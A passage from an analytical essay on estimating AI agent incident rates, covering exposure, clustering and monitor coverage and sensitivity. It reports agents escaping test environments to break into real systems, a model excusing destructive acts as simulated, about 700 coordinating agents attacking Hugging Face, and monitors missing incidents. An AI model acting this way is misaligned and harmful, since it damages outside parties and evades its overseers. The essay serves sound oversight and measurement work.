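The best-known model for such data comes from Lambert's (1992) *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, which analysed soldering faults on circuit boards at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Of the boards' 675 areas, each with 48 soldered leads, 81% had no faults and 5.2% had nine or more. Even the most complex ordinary Poisson model, which allowed for differences in materials and design, predicted only 71% and 3.7%. Lambert proposed that the process moved between a "perfect state", in which faults hardly ever happen, and an imperfect state, in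 which the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution.

Write s for the share of items in the imperfect state (the exposed share, in the language of incidents) and λ for the average count among them. The zero-inflated Poisson model is then

P(0) = (1 − s) + s × e^(−λ)

P(k) = s × e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The first line adds the structural zeros to the sampling zeros. An analyst can estimate λ from the positive counts and then work out how many zeros are of each kind. Under this model, items with two faults are λ/2 times as common as items with one. If they are half as common, λ is 1, so about 37% of the imperfect items should have no faults by chance, and any zeros beyond those are structural.

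The hurdle model, which Mullahy introduced in 1986, handles the zeros differently. Haslett, Parnell and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Excess Zeros in Count Data*, set the two side by side. In a hurdle model, one process decides whether the count is zero, and another decides how large it is if it is not:

P(0) = z

P(k) = (1 − z) × [e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!] / (1 − e^(−λ)), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

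Dividing by 1 − e^(−λ) makes the probabilities of the positive counts add up to 1 − z. Because z is the probability of a zero for any reason, a hurdle model does not estimate how many items were immune.

If every item carries some risk but the risks differ widely, the counts will include more zeros than a Poisson distribution predicts, so a surplus of zeros does not prove that any item was immune. Haslett and colleagues show that immune items and widely differing risks produce similar data, so it is often hard to tell them apart from the counts alone. They cite a 2005 comparison by Warton across 1,672 species-abundance variables, which found little need for a separate class of zeros.

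### Why yes-or-no outcomes give only a product

Lambert's method needs counts above one, but an evaluation campaign usually records only a yes or no for each episode. Let q be the probability that an exposed episode ends in an incident. An episode drawn at random then ends in an incident with probability s × q, which replaces p in the binomial formula. Because the exposed share s and the rate q appear only as a product, any two pairs with the same product fit the data equally well, as these invented cases for the July count illustrate.

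| Exposed episodes (invented) | Share of 141,006 | Observed rate among exposed | Rate over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 100% | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 1 in 333 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 60 | 0.04% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 23,501 |
| 6 | 0.004% | 1 in 1 | 1 in 23,501 |

Running ten times as many episodes would make the value in the last column more precise, but it would not determine the values in the third column. In statistical terms, s and q are not identifiable.

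The 141,000 harmless episodes are not in themselves evidence of excess zeros, though people mistake them for it. Zeros are in excess only relative to a prediction, and a binomial distribution with a low enough rate predicts any share of zeros exactly. A harmless outcome is also weak evidence that an episode was sealed, meaning that it could never have produced an incident. If 2,000 episodes were exposed at a rate of 0.3% and the rest were sealed, learning that a random episode ended harmlessly raises the probability that it was sealed only from 98.582% to 98.586%.

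Fitting a zero-inflated Poisson model to yes-or-no data doesn't help, because the chance of a "yes" becomes s × (1 − e^(−λ)), which is still a product of two unknowns. In a hurdle model, λ drops out altogether, which at least makes the problem visible. Counting every incident in an episode would help in theory, but at a rate of 0.3% per exposed episode, 2,000 exposed episodes would include on average only about 0.009 episodes with two incidents.

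Statistical software may still print estimates of both s and q. Given six affected episodes in 141,006 and uniform priors on s and q, a Bayesian calculation returns a median of about 0.7% for each. That corresponds to roughly 1,000 exposed episodes, but the 95% range for that number runs from fewer than ten to about 110,000. The medians match only because s and q are interchangeable in the formula. In *Zero-inflated Bernoulli*, a thread on a statistics software forum, a user fitted this kind of model to a medical condition with one yes-or-no answer per person, using a prior from earlier studies. A respondent doubted that the model was identifiable without some people whose true state was known.

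### What does separate them

The surest remedy is to record whether each episode had a way to reach the internet. Before the agent starts, a script can try to reach an outside address from within the environment and store the result. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and the same check would have supplied the missing denominator, the number of episodes that could have produced an incident. The check would have to be thorough, because one run only from the agent's own machine could have missed some of the routes the models used. Claude Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection, but Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the task, and the research model went through its target machines, which were online.

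Testers who deliberately give a model internet access already know the exposure. Anthropic notes that the model in the UK AI Security Institute's case had internet access by design.

A developer that did not log exposure may still be able to estimate it from a sample. Suppose staff pick 1,000 of the 141,006 episodes at random, rebuild their network settings from stored configuration files and find 14 with an open route (invented numbers). The estimated number of exposed episodes is then about 2,000, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 1,100 to 3,300. This interval is narrow enough to rule out most rows of the table above, and staff can calculate it without reading any transcripts.

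Repeated episodes of the same task also carry information if exposure belongs to the task, as a misconfigured environment does. *Mixed model and estimating equation approaches for zero inflation* (2015), written for a study of dating violence, notes that repeated yes-or-no outcomes without covariates or other differences between units reduce to a zero-inflated binomial model, "which is clearly identifiable". With two episodes per task, where s is now the share of exposed tasks, the formulas are

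P(exactly one affected) = 2 × s × q × (1 − q)

P(both affected) = s × q².

Dividing the second formula by the first removes s and leaves q / (2 × (1 − q)). In an invented campaign of 10,000 tasks, 36 tasks have one affected episode and two tasks have two. The ratio is 2/36, or 1/18, so q is 10% and s is 2%. If all tasks had the same incident rate, the expected number of tasks with two affected episodes would be about 0.04 rather than two.

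The calculation assumes that exposed tasks are equally risky, and it needs at least one task with more than one affected episode. If 200 exposed tasks were each run ten times, and each episode had a 0.3% chance of being affected, fewer than one campaign in ten would include such a task. Anthropic's count contains one, the exercise with the misleading company name. But Anthropic does not say how many times that exercise ran, and the name made it unusually risky for an exposed task.

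The remaining source of information is covariates, the recorded features of each episode. Haslett and colleagues discuss an experiment on 270 apple shoots, 64 of which grew no roots. Of those 64, 62 had received sixteen hours of light a day and two had received eight. A model that assumed the same share of extra zeros for every shoot could not capture this pattern, even though the hours of light were recorded. In an agent evaluation, the most useful features are the state of the network and whether the assigned task was solvable. Network state affects exposure, while solvability mainly affects behaviour, because an agent that can solve its task inside the test has less reason to look outside it.

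A behaviour can be spread unevenly across tasks. Anthropic reports that in about 0.025% of all its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The behaviour was concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer or website, some of which had a flaw that removed the intended solution. In certain families of these tasks, the rate was 0.65% early in training (about 26 times the overall rate) and 0.14% late in training (about 6 times).

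Putting the covariates into a regression does not by itself solve the problem. Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, studied what happens when an analyst with no prior knowledge uses the same features to predict both exposure and the event. Under suitable conditions, the data determine two sets of coefficients, but swapping the sets leaves the fit unchanged, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which set describes exposure. The analyst needs outside information or a conventional labelling rule to choose between them. Earlier work that they cite shows that the answer is unique if, among other conditions, some continuous feature affects one part of the model and not the other. The number of days since someone last checked the network might be such a feature, if it does not affect how the agent behaves.

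Tomo and colleagues also prove that ignoring the structural zeros can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. Suppose one in ten short tasks has an open network, and 0.2% of those exposed episodes end in an incident. Suppose also that one in a hundred long tasks has an open network, and 1% of those exposed episodes end in an incident. Over all episodes, long tasks look half as risky as short ones (1 in 10,000 against 1 in 5,000), although an exposed long task is five times as risky as an exposed short one. With six affected episodes, a regression could hardly detect any of this. Lambert advised using only simple models when there are few positive counts. In Lambert's simulations with 25 observations, about half of them positive, the average estimated coefficients for the perfect state were wrong by a factor of 4,500. Logging exposure removes the need to estimate these coefficients.

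### Two forecasts from the same six episodes

Suppose a log shows that 2,000 of the July campaign's 141,006 episodes were exposed. The 2,000 is an invented figure, but the campaign did have six affected episodes. The rate among exposed episodes would be 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%, which is about seventy times the rate over all episodes. The estimate's relative precision would stay about the same, because it depends mainly on the number of affected episodes. If we treat those six as independent, which is a generous assumption, the exact interval runs from 0.11% to 0.65%. Its upper end is about six times its lower end, as it would be with the full denominator.

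Both rates give the same forecast for a repeat of the same campaign, but different forecasts if the network changes. The table shows the forecast number of affected episodes in another campaign of 141,006. The range reflects only the interval around the 0.3%.

| Exposed episodes next time | Forecast from the overall rate | Forecast from the exposed rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
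| 200 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 6 | 2.2 to 13 |
| 20,000 | 6 | 60 | 22 to 131 |
| 141,006 | 6 | 423 | 155 to 921 |

The overall rate gives six every time because it contains no information about the network. The exposed rate gives a better forecast if the newly exposed episodes resemble the old ones. That is doubtful in the bottom row, where many of the newly connected tasks may give an agent little reason to leave.

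If a developer closes the open routes, its overall rate should fall to about zero, even if its agents would behave the same way when a route is open. Lambert found a similar pattern in the soldering data. Two sets of manufacturing conditions gave about the same average number of faults, but one had more perfect items and the other had fewer faults on the imperfect ones. An engineer would fix those problems differently, just as an AI developer would use better network checks to close routes and more safety training to change how agents behave when a route is open.

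The distinction matters even more when a campaign has no incidents. For a clean campaign of 141,006 episodes, the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 47,000, but this applies only to the overall rate. If 2,000 of those episodes were exposed, the limit on the rate among exposed episodes is 1 in 667. If nobody knows how many were exposed, the campaign gives no useful limit on how often the agent would cause an incident with an open connection.

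### Can the exposed set be made as small as one likes?

A sceptic could reply that "exposed" can be defined in many ways. Of the 2,000 episodes that had an open route, the agent got into somebody's system in six. The incident rate is 2% if "exposed" covers only the 300 episodes in which the agent failed to beat its assigned target, 10% if it covers only the 60 in which the agent then scanned outside addresses, and 100% if it covers only those six. (All these numbers except the six are invented.) Each definition sounds like a reasonable account of when an incident was possible, so a critic could choose whichever one made the rate look bad enough.

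Defining exposure by conditions fixed before the model acts prevents this. Someone with the configuration files and no transcript should be able to sort every episode. An open route passes this test. Scanning outside addresses fails it, because scanning is part of the behaviour the rate should measure. Suppose that, in the same set of exposed episodes, new training cuts the number in which the agent scans outside addresses from 600 to 20, and the number of break-ins from six to two. The rate among exposed episodes falls by two thirds, but the rate among episodes with scanning rises from 1% to 10%, so the narrower denominator makes an improvement look like a deterioration.

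Solvability needs care for the same reason. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable, so that condition was a result of the model's behavior. The 24-hour limit on the research model's target is a legitimate condition because it was in place at the start, but whether an episode lasted long enough to reach it depends partly on the agent.

Anthropic later built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Reporting such a high rate is legitimate if the conditions are reported with it. But these conditions were only partly fixed in advance, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour throughout each run. Anthropic says the rates are probably higher than they would be in an unchanging environment.

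The rule still lets a critic look at the incidents and then choose among conditions that were all in place beforehand. The misleading company name was there before any agent started, but few people would have thought of sorting episodes by it until agents had attacked the real company. The model in *A hybrid model for zero-inflated proportion data* (2026) has a mathematical version of this problem. It assigns structural zeros to a region of the covariates, and it is not identifiable if that region may take any form. Evaluators therefore need to fix their conditions as early as they fix their definition of an incident, and to report how many episodes remain after applying each condition, so that readers can undo any step they distrust.

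They should also count the supposedly sealed episodes separately. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability, so a configuration file could have listed that environment as sealed. An episode is a structural zero only if nothing the model did could have opened a route, and a developer may not know this in advance for agents that are good at finding vulnerabilities.

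## What if incidents come in groups with a shared cause?

The intervals so far treat episodes as independent, but Anthropic's six affected episodes shared a partner and an open internet connection, and four also shared an exercise. Anthropic also reports that none of the episodes' prompts limited where the model could look for the flag.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault brings down several things that should have failed separately. For example, if two backup pumps each failed on 1 in 100 occasions, independently of each other, both would fail on 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures came from a shared power supply that stops both, and the rest were independent, both would fail on about 1 in 925.

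The table shows three ways to interpret the July count. The interval in the third column is the exact interval for the number of causes, divided by 141,006 episodes. The fourth column is the number of causes multiplied by the average number of episodes each one affected. The last column is based on the assumption that the expected number of causes equals the observed number.

| What counts as one cause | Causes (episodes affected by each) | 95% interval for the rate of causes | Affected episodes per campaign | Chance of a clean repeat |
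|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each affected episode | 6 (1 each) | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 | 2.2 to 13 | 0.25% |
| Each incident | 3 (4, 1 and 1) | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 | 1.2 to 18 | 5% |
| The misconfiguration | 1 (6) | 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 | 0.15 to 33 | 37% |

Merging causes makes the rate of causes look lower, but it widens the range for affected episodes in both directions. The upper end rises from 13 to 33, and even 33 understates the uncertainty because the size of a typical cause is estimated from a single example.

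Which row to use depends on what will change before the next campaign. If the same partner's environments run again with the same open connection, the misconfiguration is a fixed condition, and counting all three incidents better measures what the models do under it. If the next campaign uses new partners, a new misconfiguration may or may not arise, and the July data contain only one example of a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic, the fourth incident came from the same partner, so there are now four incidents but still only one partner whose environments went wrong.

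Episodes are also an odd denominator for that purpose, because two companies misunderstand each other once per partnership, however many episodes they then run. If Anthropic had used five such partners (an invented number), the relevant fraction would be one in five, with an exact interval from 0.5% to 72%, and the 141,006 episodes would not enter the calculation.

### Hundreds of agents in one incident

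The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the extreme case. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. They installed software from a shared server, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent was one episode, so this single incident affected about 700 episodes. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that the earlier estimate had been one or two agents, so the new figure raised the number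 of affected episodes several hundredfold without changing the number of incidents.

Part of the dependence came from the tasks. In OpenAI's version of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no solution. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that only 60% to 70% of the tasks can be solved as intended. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the shared server. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, another condition that many episodes shared.

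Contact between agents also made these incidents dependent in a way that Anthropic's were not, since each of Anthropic's involved a single agent working alone. One agent posted a request for help on the evening of July 8, and three hours later 53 agents had posted messages. After an agent announced a breakthrough against Hugging Face on July 11, participation rose rapidly from about 20%. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

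OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it judged the next step unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline. If the first agent had been working alone, the episode might have ended harmlessly. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, so contact between agents made an incident more likely but not certain.

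The end of the attack was also a shared event. A large fraction of the agents on the board, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process stopped them. If they had run for another day, the count might have been well above 700.

Suppose OpenAI launched exactly 20,000 agents, an invented figure consistent with "tens of thousands". The observed rate would be 3.5%, and treating the agents as independent would give a 95% interval of 3.2% to 3.8%. That interval is far too narrow to forecast a repeat of the experiments, in which the agents might never find a way to communicate, or might find one on the first day and draw in thousands. The data contain only one message board that led to an attack, so the exact 95% interval for the number of such boards is 0.03 to 5.6 per set of experiments.

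OpenAI's agents had also built message boards in May and June, before a server rebuild wiped the messages, so agents finding each other was not a one-time accident. But those boards were not independent trials either, because the research model behind most of the July activity was in training while an earlier board existed.

### How surprising is a cluster?

When nobody has investigated the causes, the counts themselves may reveal that episodes are not equally risky. Take an invented campaign of 200 tasks with 500 episodes each, and six affected episodes in all. As in Anthropic's July count, four are in one task and the other two are in tasks of their own. If all tasks were equally risky, each affected episode would land in any given task with probability 1/200. There are 200 tasks in which a group of four could form and 15 ways to choose four episodes out of six, so the chance of such a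 group is about

200 × 15 × (1/200)⁴ = 1 in 533,000.

The exact chance of four or more in one task is 1 in 544,000. An analyst who noticed the cluster before testing for it should allow for other groupings that would have looked equally striking, such as by model or by date. But even allowing for a hundred such groupings would raise the chance to only about 1 in 5,000.

The test rules out equal risk across tasks but does not show why the risks differ. Suppose the incident requires an open internet connection, only four of the 200 tasks had one, and those four were equally risky. There would then be a 15% chance that one task contained at least four of the six affected episodes. In that case, the test result is surprising mostly because the test includes 196 tasks where the incident could not happen (structural zeros).

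Smaller clusters are weak evidence of a shared cause. If risk were equal, at least two of the six would share a task 7% of the time. The absence of a cluster is even weaker evidence against a shared cause, because three affected episodes in three different tasks could still share a partner, a prompt or a message board.

### How many independent episodes is that worth?

Statisticians measure the similarity of episodes within a group by the intraclass correlation, r. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If r is zero, two episodes of the same task are no more alike than any other two, and if r is one, every episode of a task has the same outcome. For m episodes of one task, each with variance σ², the variance of the total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ² each:

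mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Independent episodes would give a variance of mσ², so N episodes in groups of m give about as much information as N / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this formula to repeated AI runs on the same coding tasks.

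Measured correlations for ordinary test scores are high. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use problems, and found values of r between 0.30 and 0.77. The highest was for GPT-5 on the 53 easiest questions. Those 3,392 runs give only about as much information as 68 independent runs would for predicting the agent's score on new questions of the same kind. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found a pooled value of 0.39 for repeated runs under the same experimental conditions.

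With r that high, more repeats soon add little. At r = 0.39, a hundred tasks can never give more information than about 256 independent episodes, however many times each task is run. Anthropic likewise notes that, for its follow-up questions to Mythos 5, more samples from the same actions would hardly improve precision because such samples "highly correlate". Mustahsan and colleagues therefore advise spreading a fixed budget over as many tasks as possible. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. However, the confidence interval they recommend earlier in the same paper divides by the total number of runs, as if all runs were independent.

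Correlations for test scores should not be used for incidents, which are far rarer. In the invented campaign, the six affected episodes each had, on average, two other affected episodes among the 499 others in the same task, which puts r at about 2/499, or 0.4%. Even this small correlation matters with groups of 500, because it makes the design effect 1 + 499 × 0.004, or about 3. The 100,000 episodes therefore carry about as much information as 34,000 independent ones. Using the test-score correlation of 0.39 instead would reduce that to about 500. The 0.4% is very uncertain, since it comes entirely from one task.

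### Models for grouped counts

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than they would if episodes were independent and equally risky. Three models describe overdispersion, and they differ in where the extra variation enters.

The beta-binomial model draws each task's incident probability from a Beta(a, b) distribution and treats the episodes within the task as independent given that probability. The variance of a task's count is the binomial variance times the design effect, with r = 1 / (a + b + 1). *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also uses a Beta prior and a binomial count for each prompt. Matching the model to the invented campaign gives a ≈ 0.015 and b ≈ 252. With these values, nearly all tasks have almost no risk of an incident, and a few account for most of the risk.

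The negative binomial model can describe variation between whole campaigns. It assumes a Poisson count whose expected value itself varies, following a Gamma distribution with mean μ and shape k. A small k means large differences between campaigns:

variance = μ + μ²/k, and P(0) = (1 + μ/k)^(−k).

Clustering can make the rule of three's upper limit much too low. If P(0) is set to 5%, the limit rises from 3 expected incidents to 19 if k is 1, and to about 200 if k is 0.5. For 141,006 clean episodes, the upper limit on the average rate would rise from 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 7,400 or 1 in 700, respectively. A single campaign gives no information about k, so a developer with one clean campaign cannot check the assumption behind its limit. Several campaigns with different partners, prompts and infrastructure would help more than a single campaign of the same total size.

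In 1920, Greenwood and Yule used the negative binomial to model accidents among munitions workers, assuming that some workers were more accident-prone than others. Feller pointed out in 1943 that the same distribution arises if everyone starts out equal and each accident makes the next more likely. Counts alone therefore cannot show whether incidents came from a shared misconfiguration or from agents influencing one another. Telling these apart requires reading the transcripts or checking whether the agents shared a channel.

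The compound Poisson model separates the number of causes from their size. Causes occur at random with an expected number λ, and each affects S episodes:

mean = λ × E[S], and variance = λ × E[S²],

where E[ ] denotes an average. The three July incidents affected four, one and one episodes, so the average size is 2 and the average squared size is 6. With λ = 3, the mean is 6 and the variance is 18, three times what a Poisson count would have. Squaring the sizes gives large causes enormous weight, and one cause of size 700 contributes as much to the variance as 490,000 causes of size one.

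This model is the most useful of the three for incidents because it separates the number of causes from the number of incidents per cause, and different measures reduce each. Checking network connections before a campaign reduces the number of causes. Isolating agents from each other, or halting a campaign at the first alarm, reduces the number of incidents per cause. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and an alert that early might have limited or prevented the attack. The model's weakness is that group sizes are hard to predict from a few examples, as nobody could have forecast a group of 700 from groups of four, one and one.

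### Why robust standard errors fail here

Economists usually deal with grouped data by computing cluster-robust standard errors, which do not require an estimate of r. The method adds up the errors within each group, squares each group's total and sums the squares. In the invented campaign, the average rate implies 0.03 affected episodes per task, so the sum is

(4 − 0.03)² + 2 × (1 − 0.03)² + 197 × (0 − 0.03)² = 15.8 + 1.9 + 0.2 = 17.8 (after rounding).

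Its square root gives a standard error of 4.2 affected episodes, compared with 2.4 if the episodes were independent. The correction goes in the right direction, but the resulting interval runs from −2.3 to 14.3, and a single task accounts for 88% of the sum.

The method needs many groups that each contribute a little. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) quotes a rule of thumb that 30 to 40 groups are "like approaching infinity", but warns that groups of unequal size lower the effective number. Here, the estimate of the variance depends mostly on three of the 200 tasks, because the other 197 contribute almost nothing, even though all the tasks are equal in size. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) examined a related problem, in which a few large groups dominate, and judged that the usual method may have misled readers of up to 77% of 31 articles in two leading economics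 journals.

Resampling whole groups does not solve the problem. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) sensibly uses this method in a safety test where six models answered the same prompts, drawing prompts with replacement instead of individual answers. In the invented campaign, however, 5% of such samples would include none of the three affected tasks, so the lower end of the interval would be zero.

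Comparisons can go wrong in the opposite direction, as when an analyst compares the one misconfigured partner with all the others. The fitted rate for that partner equals its observed rate, so its errors add up to exactly zero, and the cluster-robust standard error makes a rate based on one partner look almost perfectly known. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains that adding more unaffected groups does not help and may make things worse. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) advises against reporting these standard errors when only one group is affected.

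*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found that leaving out one group at a time gives much more reliable results, although they are still poor when few groups are affected. Leaving out a group is a good check even when it can't provide a trustworthy interval. In the invented campaign, leaving out the task with four affected episodes lowers the rate from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 50,000.

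### Reporting causes, affected episodes or both

A single incident count can mislead readers whether the developer counts affected episodes or causes. If OpenAI counted only affected episodes, readers who applied the exact interval to 700 would wrongly conclude that the figure was accurate to within about 7%. If it counted only causes, the attack on Hugging Face would count as one incident, the same as one agent's break-in at one company.

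Counting causes also lets a developer make its record look better by defining a cause broadly. "Inadequate network checks" would cover all of Anthropic's incidents, and perhaps several years of future ones. A workable rule is to group two affected episodes together if one specific repair would have prevented both, or if material from one agent reached the other, as also happened in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. The grouping can still depend on which repair is considered. Closing the partner's internet connection would have prevented all six affected episodes in July, while renaming the fictional company might have prevented only four.

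Publishing both counts and the size of each group removes most of the difficulty. The July entry would be "one partner, three exercises, and four, one and one affected episodes", which is enough to reconstruct every row of the first table in this section. OpenAI's entry would be one message board, about 1,200 agents in contact and about 700 in the attack. It would still lack a denominator, because OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched.

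## How many incidents did the search miss?

The intervals so far assume that the search found every incident, but Anthropic's July search missed the fourth break-in.

A search can miss an incident because it never examines the episode, or because it examines the episode but fails to detect the incident. Coverage is the share of episodes the search examines, and sensitivity is the share of true incidents it flags within those episodes. Developers need to measure the two separately because low coverage and low sensitivity have different remedies. Running the same search on more logs raises coverage, but a search with poor sensitivity can still miss the same kinds of incidents.

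### Episodes that nobody examined

The July omission happened because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had an internet connection, including the log of the fourth break-in. Anthropic had many transcripts and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses how to look through the logs. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

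No statistical analysis of the July results could have revealed this gap, because the results contained no information about the omitted episodes. A developer can find such gaps by comparing the list of episodes searched with a list from another source, such as the records of the computers that ran them.

In Anthropic's wider September scan, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts (about one in 52) that a first filter had flagged for signs of internet access. Filtering makes a scan of this size practical, but the reviewer can't recover incidents that the filter drops, so the scan's overall sensitivity is the product of the two stages' sensitivities. To use invented figures, if the filter passes on 95% of true incidents and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, the whole scan finds 76%.

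Before July, Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. In August it said its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. If a developer samples at random and knows what share it sampled, dividing the count by that share gives an unbiased estimate. But a sample can easily miss rare events. A random 10% sample of the July campaign would have had a 53% chance of containing none of the six affected episodes.

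Over three weeks, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through one OpenAI interface was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents, the figure was 99.2%.

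"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Between May and July, on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic probably did not reach one, although OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a firm estimate. The monitor also appeared to fail on fewer than 0.2% of requests. Multiplying 99.2% by 90% and 99.8% gives an actual coverage of about 89%. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI had said in March that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. That figure may have been accurate then, but it would have been a poor estimate for May to July.

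The estimates also leave out agents on an internal research service whose size the testers could not determine. When the testers began on July 21, the monitoring system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, though OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some between March and June. OpenAI fixed the Codex gap during the exercise and now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

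A rate per episode requires knowing the share of episodes searched, which can differ from the share of traffic searched. If a monitor misses 10% of the traffic, it may have missed one episode in ten completely or a tenth of every episode. Incidents are also spread unevenly across episodes. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in July came from tests with an open connection, which most of its hacking tests lacked, so the overlooked episodes were probably riskier than average. A search that covers 95% of episodes may therefore cover well under 95% of incidents.

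### Incidents that a monitor read and passed over

A back-test runs a monitor on the log of a known incident to see whether it would have raised an alarm. Anthropic back-tested its offline monitor, which reviews logs after the agent has acted, on the three incidents from July. The monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to look for dangerous behaviour, and a second-stage filter. Anthropic built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage but also expected it to catch unusually reckless actions.

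In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only user messages, commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

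An incident rate depends on whether each episode reaches someone who can recognise the incident, and these percentages of flagged actions don't measure that directly. One per cent of 1,881 actions is about 19, so a rule that sent every episode with at least one flag to a person would have caught this one. A developer may have good reason not to adopt such a rule, because a harmless hacking exercise also consists largely of actions that look like attacks. The rise from 1% to 50% of actions shows only that the episode became much more likely to reach someone who could recognise the incident.

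Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. The monitor flagged the incident with the internal research model, but probably only because the model's reasoning identified the harm the model had caused. It flagged none of the user messages, commands or results in that transcript. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors that can read a model's reasoning generally do better than monitors that see only its actions. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review any episode flagged by either version, though this would produce more false alarms.

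The monitor also flagged about 50% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, so it would have caught two of the three incidents. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of three is 9% to 99%. Anthropic's September scan found all four known incidents again, but the interval for four out of four still extends down to 40%. A back-test can include only incidents that somebody has already found, and those are likely to be easier to detect than the rest.

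### Correcting the count

If we know the coverage and the sensitivity, correcting the rate takes one division:

true rate ≈ confirmed incidents / (episodes × coverage × sensitivity).

Suppose the July search had covered 90% of the 141,006 episodes and recognised 70% of the incidents in them (both percentages are invented). The denominator would shrink to about 88,800, and three incidents would imply a rate of 1 in 29,600 instead of 1 in 47,002. A developer that has already removed unexamined episodes from the denominator should leave coverage out of the formula, or it will correct for those episodes twice.

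When the search finds no incidents, the formula gives zero however poor the search was, but the upper limit still depends on coverage and sensitivity. The rule of three becomes 3 / (episodes × coverage × sensitivity). For a campaign of 141,006 episodes with no incidents found, 90% coverage and 50% sensitivity raise the limit from 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 21,000. If the sensitivity could be close to zero, the campaign provides no useful limit.

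The formula assumes that unexamined episodes are as risky as examined ones, and its inputs are estimates. Suppose that coverage is between 75% and 94%, the range estimated for OpenAI, and that a monitor caught 8 of 10 test cases, an invented result. The exact interval for the monitor's sensitivity is then 44% to 97%. For the July count, combining the extremes of every range gives a rate between 1 in 209,000 and 1 in 5,400. That is wider than necessary, because the errors will rarely all shift the rate in the same direction. An analyst can get a fairer range by simulation, drawing a plausible value for each quantity thousands of times and calculating the rate each time.

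A rough formula shows which quantity deserves the most effort. If the errors are independent, their squared relative sizes approximately add up:

(relative error of the rate)² ≈ 1/k + (1 − s) / (m × s) + (relative error of coverage)²,

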